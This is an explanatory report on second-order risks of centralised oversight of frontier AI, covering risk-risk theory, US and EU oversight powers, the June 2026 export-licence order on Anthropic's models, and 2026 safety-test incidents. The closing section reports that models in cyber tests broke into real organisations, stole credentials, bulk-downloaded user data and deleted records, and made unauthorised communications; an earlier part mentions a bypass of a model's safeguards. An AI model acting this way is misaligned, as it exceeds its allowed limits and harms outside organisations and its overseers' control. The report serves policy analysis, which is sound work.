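# Second-order risks created by centralised oversight of advanced AI

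## What second-order risks are, and who oversees advanced AI today

A second-order risk is a risk created or increased by a measure meant to reduce another risk. For example, airbags save adults in car crashes but have killed small children, and a drug that lowers blood pressure has side effects. Risk analysts use "target risk" for the danger a measure is meant to reduce, and "countervailing risk" for a second-order risk they weigh against it.

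Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and governments fear that they could also help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. In response, several governments have adopted or planned centralised oversight, in which one body, or a few, can permit, test, restrict or stop an activity for everyone. The strictest form is licensing, under which nobody may carry on an activity without an authority's permission. A milder form uses a central evaluation body, a public or officially recognised organisation whose tests of AI models others rely on.

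Either form can go wrong. Regulatory capture is the steering of regulation towards the regulated industry's interests and away from the public's. False assurance is trusting an official approval more than the underlying test justifies. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), a theoretical paper on AI regulation, links false assurance to the growth of audits and certificates, which may lead officials to mistake a complete file for an understanding of the system. The paper also describes displacement, in which regulation moves harm from regulated fields to unregulated ones and from visible companies to obscure ones, where nobody is measuring it. Both mechanisms are plausible, but showing displacement in a particular case requires evidence that harm grew elsewhere because of the rule.

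### What counts as a second-order risk

In *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, Duke University law professor Wiener (1998) compared the regulating state to a doctor. Wiener used "iatrogenic", the medical word for injuries caused by treatment, to separate second-order risks from ordinary costs. Ordinary costs resemble triage, where a hospital that treats one patient has less time and money for the next. A second-order risk is like a patient's bad reaction to a medicine, which would happen even if the medicine were free and the hospital had unlimited supplies.

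A developer's bill for a government safety test and the weeks its engineers spend answering questions are therefore costs. They may be good reasons against the test, but they are not second-order risks. The possibility that a thief steals the copy of the model given to the testers is a second-order risk, however cheap the test. Some economists convert costs into deaths, on the ground that poorer people live shorter lives. Wiener also keeps this calculation separate from second-order risks, since it only restates the costs in another unit.

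Lost protection does count as a second-order risk, though. One of Wiener's examples is asbestos, which causes cancer but also made excellent brake linings, so a ban might increase road deaths. By the same reasoning, a rule creates a second-order risk for hospital patients if it delays a model that hospitals would have used to find security holes in their networks. The developer's lost sales during the delay are still a cost rather than a second-order risk.

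A measure can also fail. If government testers miss a dangerous ability in a model and approve it, the target risk is unchanged. The public has paid for a test that did nothing, but nobody is in more danger than before. If, however, a hospital takes the approval as proof of safety and connects the model to systems it would otherwise have kept closed, the extra exposure is a second-order risk caused by false assurance.

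The second-order risks of a measure include only the risk it adds to what would exist without it. Workers who strip asbestos out of buildings can get hurt, but Wiener points out that they would have faced some danger in whatever other job they took, so only the difference should be attributed to the asbestos rules. Similarly, people were using untested AI models before any government thought of testing, and a thief can steal a model from its developer as well as from a testing agency. Oversight is therefore responsible only for the additional use of untested models, or the additional chance of theft, that it causes.

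This is a demanding standard, and Wiener admits that some of the examples in his own field are "no doubt exaggerated". He also thinks three decades of risk regulation almost certainly did more good than harm, but concedes that this is hard to check because it requires knowing what would have happened without the regulation.

### The four types

Most of this vocabulary comes from *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), in which Graham and Wiener sorted countervailing risks into four types, based on whether the new risk is of the same kind as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people. The AI examples that follow are hypothetical.

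In a risk offset, an action that reduces a risk to some people also exposes them to more risk of the same kind. Suppose a government holds back a model because criminals could use it to break into hospital computer systems. If hospital technicians needed that model to find security flaws before criminals did, the restriction protects patients from some break-ins but makes others more likely.

A risk substitution replaces one risk with a different kind of risk to the same people. For example, if a regulator restricts a chatbot because it gives dangerous medical advice to distressed users, those users might move to an obscure app that gives sound advice but leaks their conversations.

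A risk transfer moves the same kind of risk on to other people. If officials let only some banks use a powerful model early to repair their software, attackers may turn to the other banks. The passenger airbag also transfers risk, because it saves some adults from dying in a crash but kills some children.

In a risk transformation, reducing one risk creates a different risk for different people. For example, a testing agency that wants to prevent biological attacks at home may store copies of several companies' models in one place. A foreign intelligence service that broke in could use the models to track dissidents abroad.

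The word "substitution" on its own usually just means a shift from the restricted product or activity to another that carries its own risks. Such a shift can lead to any of the four types. Users who leave a restricted chatbot for an unrestricted one that gives equally bad advice have substituted one product for another, but the result is an offset in the terms of *Risk vs. Risk*.

Nobody knows how common each type is. In *The low‐carbon risk society*, Sovacool (2024) gathered 75 examples from published work, most of them on health and the environment, and counted 25 risk substitutions, 19 offsets, 17 transformations and 14 transfers. He chose the examples for variety and does not present them as a representative sample. They show that all four types occur in many fields, but not how often regulation produces any of them or how severe they are.

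### How to weigh them

The weighing rule is a sum:

Net effect = reduction in target risk + side benefits − countervailing risks

Wiener's version has only the first and last terms. The sum should include side benefits because a measure can do unintended good, and counting only its harmful side effects gives a one-sided result. Sovacool acknowledges this limitation in his own study of solar panels and electric cars, which leaves out both their side benefits and the climate damage that would result from not building them.

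The following example applies the rule to invented numbers. In one country, attackers using frontier models would cause 1,000 deaths a year, mostly by shutting down hospitals. The government begins to test every frontier model before release, which prevents 30 per cent of those deaths. Developers also repair ordinary faults that the testers report, which saves another 40 lives. But the tests delay tools that defenders need, causing 120 deaths, and drive some users to untested models, causing another 60. There is also a 1 per cent chance each year that someone steals material from the testing agency and uses it to cause 5,000 deaths, an average of 50 a year. The second and third columns of the table each change one estimate.

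| Lives saved (+) or lost (−) per year, all invented | First estimate | Theft has a 4% chance | Tests prevent only 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in target risk | +300 | +300 | +150 |
| Side benefits | +40 | +40 | +40 |
| Delayed defensive tools | −120 | −120 | −120 |
| Shift to untested models | −60 | −60 | −60 |
| Theft from the testing agency | −50 | −200 | −50 |
| **Net effect** | **+110** | **−40** | **−40** |

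With the other figures fixed, the measure does net harm once the yearly chance of theft passes 3.2 per cent. Ten years without a theft would be weak evidence that an agency is below that threshold. An agency with a yearly chance of 1 per cent has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten years without a theft, and one with a yearly chance of 4 per cent still has about a 66 per cent chance. In the last column, no countervailing risk has grown, but the measure still does net harm because the tests do too little good to outweigh their side effects.

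A measure that once reduced overall risk can also come to increase it, without itself changing, as the risk it targets shrinks. England made smallpox vaccination compulsory in 1853 and voluntary again in 1948. By then, according to Wiener, the vaccine was causing more cases than the almost extinct virus.

A net reduction in risk shows only that a measure is better than doing nothing. Wiener recommends choosing the available measure with the largest difference between the target risk it removes and the countervailing risk it adds. He rejects ignoring side effects, but he also rejects "do no harm" as a formal test because it would forbid a measure that saved thousands of lives but caused one death. Because analysis takes time and effort, governments should do more of it when the stakes are higher and less when the need to act is more urgent. He warns against assuming the worst about the target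 risk while demanding hard proof of every side effect, since this double standard can lead a government to adopt measures that raise total risk.

Often the best response is a measure that lowers both risks, which Wiener calls "risk-superior". A smart airbag that protected adults without harming children would be an example. In the invented country, giving hospital technicians early access to the tested models might cut deaths caused by delay from 120 to 20, which would raise the net gain from 110 lives to 210.

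A sum also does not show who gains and who loses. By early 1997, passenger airbags had saved 164 people and killed 32 children, according to official figures that Wiener cites. Few parents would have thought the net gain in lives was enough to justify the children's deaths.

Wiener blames most excessive side effects on fragmentation, because each agency handles one danger and has little reason to watch how its rules affect other agencies' areas. Part of his remedy is an office with authority over the specialists, a kind of family doctor for risk. On this view, a central AI authority could produce fewer second-order risks than several narrow ones, provided that its mandate covered the side effects. If it were responsible for only one danger, it would have the same narrow view but power over everyone. The risks therefore depend a good deal on who may decide what, and on which grounds.

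### Who can test or stop a frontier model

As of December 2026, the European Union has the broadest standing powers to oversee advanced AI. Its 2024 AI Act has imposed duties on developers of new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. The Office can demand documents and information, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if needed. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Developers of the largest models must notify the Commission, but they do not need a licence or other permission before release.

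US federal policy on advanced AI is mostly voluntary. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at cyberattacks. Senior officials who had spent months dismissing such dangers then began to talk about a mandatory system like the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines, according to the lawyer Charlie Bullock. On 2 June President Trump signed a milder measure, Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It allows the government up to 30 days with certain models before their public release. An earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*.

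Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and defends secret government networks, decides which models are "covered frontier models". The director bases this decision on a classified set of tests of cyber capabilities. A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", who can receive it before the public does. The developer may also work with officials to choose those partners.

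The order instructs agencies, but developers may decline to take part. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or clearance of AI models. This does not ban licensing, because the order leaves intact any powers agencies hold under other laws. The June 2026 licence order on Anthropic's models had to rest on such a power.

The order reflects several of the risks described above. To guard against theft from the overseer, it calls for protection against insiders and for confidentiality when developers hand over a model. It also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. This would be a risk-superior move in Wiener's sense if it works, but closer to a risk transfer if only large firms become trusted partners. The NSA's standard covers only cyber capabilities,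 so it would exclude a model that could help with a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking.

The United States also has a civilian testing institute in the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave it that name in June 2025; it was previously the US AI Safety Institute. Congress has never formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, but the House draft described there would do so and provide 100 million dollars a year for three years. CAISI reviews some models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Index.vn's *Americans for Responsible Innovation urges US to vet AI models*. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation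 and Technology. The government set it up in 2023 without a statute, and it too tests models by agreement with their developers. Both institutes are central evaluation bodies in that others rely on their results, but neither can order a company to withhold a model.

Among proposals in Congress to change American oversight, the American AI Security Act comes closest to requiring a licence for release. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it in the House on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, describes its terms. The Commerce Department would write the rules. Developers would have to give the NSA their covered models, with information on training, safety tests and deployment plans, before first release and again after substantial changes. The NSA would check whether the models could enable serious cyberattacks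 or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, a wider remit than it has under Trump's order. It would have 30 days, extendable once by another 30, and in general a developer could deploy the model only after acting on the agency's recommendations.

The bill's licence requirement would lapse if the NSA missed its deadline, and the developer could then release the model. This clause is meant to stop an overworked agency from blocking useful models by failing to review them. But the models that take longest to understand would be the most likely to be released unexamined, and a customer who knows that the law requires an NSA review may assume that one took place. How much this matters would depend on the NSA's staff and on when the review period starts.

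Gottheimer told an audience on 17 November that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. Others would rely on registered private evaluators. His bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation", according to a quote in New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

Other proposals would let officials intervene in an emergency. The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in June, would allow the Commerce Secretary to suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, according to *Reps Lieu and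 Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft under which the government could block a release and the company could appeal to a federal court. The negotiators had published no text as of mid-September. A few bills go further and would require permission to train an advanced model.

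None of these proposals was law at the start of December, but the elections of 3 November changed their prospects. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The new members take their seats in January, when all unfinished bills lapse and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would expand the reporting of safety incidents and require audits where AI systems help to build their successors.

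Trump could still veto a mandatory review. Overriding him would take two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so a mandatory review can become law only if a good number of Republicans support it or Trump changes his mind about section 3(c). Crowell & Moring expects pressure for new rules on frontier models but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

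## The June 2026 licence order on Anthropic's models

Congress has never required a licence for a frontier model, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give any foreigner access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everybody. The department withdrew the order after 18 days. By then critics had blamed the order for various side effects, and enough evidence has since come out to check some of their claims.

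### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards that block requests for help with hacking, including many harmless ones. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Anthropic's strongest models to find and fix security holes. Before the release, US officials, the British AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours helping Anthropic attack Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, as reported in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models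 being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. He wrote that, until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for a licence before transferring either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person". That term in export law covers everyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so it included some of Anthropic's own staff. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to Gizmodo, the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. A programmer's script that was sending Fable 5 a greeting every minute that evening got its last reply just before 9:58 pm (Willison, 2026).

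Anthropic's engineers and government officials then talked almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

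### The legal instrument

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that a certain kind of transaction now needs an export licence. BIS normally publishes its rules on which goods, software and technical information need a licence to leave the country. It has used is-informed letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but the letter to Anthropic covered every foreigner in the world.

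Lutnick relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown examined on Mondaq. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

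Both provisions concern exports, and it is doubtful that answering a user's question through Fable 5 counts as one. Under export law, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's home country. But a Fable user never sees the source code or the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions are still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

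The government could answer that access may give away some of the technology after all, because a foreign laboratory can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own model on the replies, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this argument weak. The regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the rule on transfers inside the country, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat with Fable a controlled release.

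Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government and called its authority plausible. He suggested that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, such as those containing information needed to build a cyberattack tool. That theory avoids the problem of remote access, but Lutnick's letter named the models without specifying any kind of answer. The theory also fits badly with a worldwide ban, since most people do not ask Fable about cyberattacks. Rozenshtein thought the government would have to defend the ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's safeguards could not be trusted to stop dangerous answers.

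On the military intelligence provision, Mayer Brown accepted that there was public evidence for the worry about foreign intelligence services, given what the models can reportedly do. However, it knew of no precedent for using that worry to justify requiring a licence for every foreigner regardless of country or purpose, as the order did.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court on 23 June to strike down the order. Lutnick withdrew it a week later but did not give up his claim to the power to issue it. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary route in Executive Order 14409, according to S&P Global (2026).

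### The dispute over the danger

Lutnick wrote in his letter that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. He did not explain how they would use them. He also did not mention cybersecurity, although the affair began with a cybersecurity finding by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon is unlikely to have reported this maliciously, because it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

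David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest public account of the government's case, which Rozenshtein summarises. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated the bypass, that it made a cyber weapon usable, and that officials had asked Anthropic to repair Fable or withdraw it. He said Anthropic refused, and that officials issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort.

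Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. It later published a retest in which three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Amazon's report also contained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and all eight models Anthropic tried could reproduce it, including its small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

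Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, a security researcher whom the company brought in to assess Amazon's concerns, gives it some independent support. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that she read Amazon's findings and described them as defensive work. The government has published no test that contradicts her. When members of Congress asked Kessler whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing institute. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after the repair and considered both versions extraordinarily strong. This account of CAISI's view comes only from Anthropic, but if it is accurate, the government's own testers did not share the alarm.

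On this evidence, the order probably did little to reduce the risk it targeted. An attacker who lost Fable could have got the same help from a weaker model. The order did lead Anthropic to train a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter's value depends on whether the technique was dangerous, which is disputed. Officials may hold classified evidence about foreign intelligence services that would change this assessment.

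### Effects on defenders

Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, organised an open letter to Lutnick and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. It had more than 40 signatures by the evening of Sunday 14 June, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, and 76 by Monday morning, according to Cybersecurity Dive. By 16 June nearly 150 people had signed, including security executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. The signatories argued that the order had deprived defenders of the best models while attackers were catching up.

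Glasswing members lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to partners abroad. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that companies had been using an earlier preview of Mythos to look for flaws and test their defences, and that the restriction gave them less time to prepare.

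It is much less clear that the order made anybody less safe. The signatories wrote that Anthropic's models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and that many of them used other models every day. If so, the order took little away from either attackers or defenders. SC Media reported that Zack Korman, who co-founded a security start-up, told the signatories that their claims contradicted each other and that most defenders had never had access to Mythos. Fable was awkward to use for security work because its safeguards blocked so much of it. Five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) criticised the order in a letter of 3 August but named no break-in or delayed repair that it had caused.

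One effect outlasted the order. Anthropic admits that its new filter blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, but does not say how much more often. Fable passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, so the programmer still gets an answer, but perhaps a worse one. This is a small second-order risk of lost protection, because some of that debugging would have made software safer.

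Stamos, one of the signatories, told Axios that the administration had set a precedent against American models doing defensive security research. Other signatories expected developers to remove useful abilities rather than risk punishment. The new filter is a step in that direction, but it is weak evidence of a trend because Anthropic had already made Fable more restrictive than any of its earlier models before the government objected.

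A cyber lawyer who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg Government predicted that developers would stop cooperating with voluntary government tests, since they could now lose a product over a bad result. So far the opposite has happened. As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to future models, staff to work with their testers, and computing power for their research. But Anthropic could be cooperating out of fear as easily as out of trust, and Kessler's remark about the tools at his disposal suggests that BIS would be content with either.

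### Movement to other models and trust abroad

Several critics predicted that customers would leave American models for Chinese ones. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them without a company watching for misuse. Gloster warned more generally that a blunt restriction would push people into less transparent channels.

The senators cited a Chinese laboratory on a US export blacklist whose share price roughly doubled after the order. The figures fit Zhipu, which makes the model GLM-5.2. Its shares rose 32.8 per cent in one day, according to the South China Morning Post. But Zhipu had just released GLM-5.2 for free download, the day after Anthropic's shutdown, so investors had two pieces of news to react to. The shares had also been rising steeply for months, and the newspaper's figures imply that they were already at nearly seven times their January issue price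 before that day's jump. Some investors clearly did bet that the order would help Zhipu, as The Next Web's *Zhipu weighs multibillion-dollar raise after 2,000% surge* argued, but they were still only predicting where customers would go.

After the order, Forkast reported that Chinese models handled 46.4 per cent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers switch easily between models from different companies. American models handled 35.7 per cent. These shares show that Chinese models were popular, but figures from a single point in time cannot show whether the order made them more so. Price is an obvious alternative explanation. According to Fortune (2026), DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost 3.48 dollars per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), while Fable 5 cost 50 dollars, about fourteen times as much.

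Ramp, which issues payment cards to businesses, tracks AI purchases by 70,000 of them. In July, when Fable was back on sale, these businesses spent more of their Anthropic budget on two older, cheaper models, according to figures published by Willison. Opus 4.8 alone accounted for 28 per cent. Willison takes this as a sign that Fable's price had limited its use. Opus 4.8 also stayed available throughout the shutdown, so a business that lost Fable could have switched to it without leaving Anthropic. The Ramp figures do not include customers who left. However, OpenAI's annualised revenue rose by 35 per cent between the start of July and a report from later in the quarter that Willison quotes, so customers do not appear to have abandoned American models in general.

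The clearest documented case of substitution was caused by American developers' own safeguards, not the June order. In July, OpenAI's models broke into another company's network during a test. According to the senators, the victim had to investigate with a Chinese model because American ones refused to help with the forensic work. The case shows that over-restrictive filters can lead a defender to use another model, but it would be evidence against the June order only if the order had made the filters stricter.

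South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* reported on 23 June that developers and businesses around the world were reconsidering their dependence on American technology. That is believable, since foreign customers had just watched Washington remove a product overnight. But changing supplier is harder than reconsidering one. The senators wrote only that allies "may question" whether American systems would be available, and named no government that had switched.

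### Use against a company already in dispute

Anthropic was already fighting the administration when Lutnick's letter arrived. It had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a "supply chain risk". Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, said defence contractors would therefore have to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. Most legal experts thought the statute did not support this, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic sued in March, and the case was still running on 18 June, the date of EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), in which civil-liberties groups supported the company.

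Several facts fit the suspicion that the June order continued the government's earlier actions against Anthropic. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Hegseth celebrated the order and said it proved the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The administration also called Moussouris a "radical Democrat", though she had helped the Defense Department set up a programme for reporting security flaws.

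Other facts count against the idea that the order came from a grudge. If Reuters' source is right, the government had approved Fable's release three days before, which would be odd if it saw Anthropic as an enemy. The warning came from Amazon, and Lutnick settled within three weeks. He also holds a different office from Hegseth, and an official with no grudge might have panicked at news of a bypass. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", though he would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House.

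There is no proof of retaliation, but there is good evidence that the procedure would have allowed it. Lutnick could stop a product used by hundreds of millions of people with a private letter to one company, and Kessler confirmed that BIS needed no sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, expected companies to respond by competing for political favour instead of for customers. That would be a kind of regulatory capture, though officials would direct much of it.

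### Limited releases after June

On 26 June, the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had shown the model to the government beforehand and, at the government's request, released it first to a "small group of trusted partners" whose names officials knew. Forkast reported that there were about 20 organisations in the group. OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step towards wider access, and the general launch followed in July.

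The administration soon asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 too, which weakens the theory that it only wanted to hurt Anthropic. OpenAI agreed to a delay before launch, while Anthropic had to recall a product that customers had already built into their work. An agreed delay is much less disruptive, but it leaves no order for a customer to challenge in court. It can also shift risk to organisations that are not on the list, though nobody has yet shown that this happened in the few weeks when GPT-5.6 was restricted.

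The settlement with Anthropic was similarly informal. Lutnick lifted the order after the company agreed to look for security risks, deal with them and cooperate with the government, according to a letter described by DW. He said publicly that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). Other developers could learn very little from that about which models the government would tolerate. The law firm Spencer Fane summed up the position in the title *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

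Objections came from both parties. At the July hearing Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation meant more national security. On 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, asked Trump to publish the confidential framework for reviewing models under his executive order. The groups warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture and disadvantage smaller laboratories.

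### Notice, reasons and appeal

Anthropic had said that government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Stamos's letter asked for "appropriate time given to remediate", according to Defense One (2026), and the senators wanted notice, published standards and a way to appeal. These safeguards would have affected different parts of the June episode, and some would have made less difference than their supporters suggest.

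More time to comply would probably have helped most. Anthropic built its new filter within the 18 days, so with a two-week deadline it might have made the same repair without a shutdown. It might also have worked out how to check users' nationality. A narrower order would not have helped much by itself. Even if Lutnick had banned only Chinese and Russian users, Anthropic could not have identified them that evening and might still have switched Fable off for everyone.

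Giving developers notice is risky because a dangerous model stays online while its developer repairs it. Two more weeks of Fable would have added almost no risk if Anthropic's retest was sound, but could have added a great deal if Sacks was right about a usable cyber weapon. The senators therefore asked for separate standards for emergencies. One option is a short suspension that lapses unless officials justify it within days.

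Sacks also claims that Anthropic had a chance to repair the model and declined. The public cannot check this because there is no published record of the exchange. A written request with a deadline would have shown who was telling the truth.

Publishing reasons would have made it harder for officials to single out one company. To justify restricting Fable, they would have had to say what it could do that GPT-5.5 could not. If there was no difference, consistency required them to leave Fable alone or restrict its rivals too, and Anthropic warned that restricting them all would halt new releases across the industry. Officials could have given reasons without publishing the technique itself, which attackers could use. The senators were willing to receive the sensitive part in a classified annex.

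Officials and developers also lacked a common scale for rating how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scale rates a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's retest is right. Such a scale would be useful, but these companies sell the products it would be used to judge, so a government that adopted it as written would risk regulatory capture.

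A right of appeal would have helped Fable's users least. Legion LegalTech took 11 days to file its lawsuit and the episode lasted 18, so an ordinary appeal would have come too late. The right would mainly help by making officials more careful, since they would expect a judge to read their reasons. It would not cover a case like GPT-5.6, where officials made a request and the company agreed. The senators seem to have noticed this gap, because they asked what legal authority the government relies on when it informally seeks changes to a model under threat of export controls. If companies could appeal only against formal orders, officials would have a reason to make more informal requests.

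## Safety tests in 2026 that affected real organisations

Anthropic and the Commerce Department disagreed about what Fable 5 could do. Testing a model is the obvious way to settle such a dispute, but testing a dangerous ability can itself be dangerous. To find out whether a model can break into a computer network, a tester has to let it try. Testers often switch off filters like Fable 5's, because leaving them on reveals more about the filters than about the model. Some also give the model internet access, because real attackers would have it. Outsiders are then safe only as long as the model stays within the exercise.

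In 2026, models acted outside the limits of safety tests run by a developer, a private contractor and a government institute. The developer's accident has little to do with centralised oversight, since companies test their own models whether or not anyone oversees them. The accidents at the contractor and the institute are more relevant because several developers relied on each of these testers.

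### OpenAI's own tests and Hugging Face

In July OpenAI tested the hacking abilities of several of its models with reduced safeguards. The models broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also got into other outside systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

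OpenAI's staff did not at first realise that their test had caused the attack. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that, after an internal investigation, the staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that it had already done so. OpenAI (2026) made the incident public on 21 July. In a letter asking Anthropic whether anyone there had missed similar signs, the Texas congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote that one of OpenAI's teams had noticed unauthorised communication by the models in late May, but that nobody had escalated the matter.

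OpenAI has since quarantined the research model at the centre of the incident. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists planned changes, including tighter network controls, more monitoring and a central incident response team. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only what the models did between 7 and 13 July. That period does not include the warnings in May.

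No public authority ordered or ran this test, but a law that made developers run many more such tests would be responsible for the extra accidents.

### One contractor and four developers

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic found that its Claude models had broken into a total of three real organisations in six of 141,006 test runs, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Irregular, an Israeli start-up, had built the tests. Anthropic thought they had no internet connection, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

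The most serious harm was to a company whose web address happened to match a fictional target's name. Anthropic first reported stolen credentials and access to several hundred rows of real data. In a later, longer assessment, it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another incident, harmful code ran on 15 outside systems, including one belonging to a security company that lost credentials. Anthropic told the organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything.

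Anthropic's first search had missed a fourth incident from January, which came to light only in August, when staff were collecting records for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity, covering much more than cybersecurity tests, and found no other case as serious.

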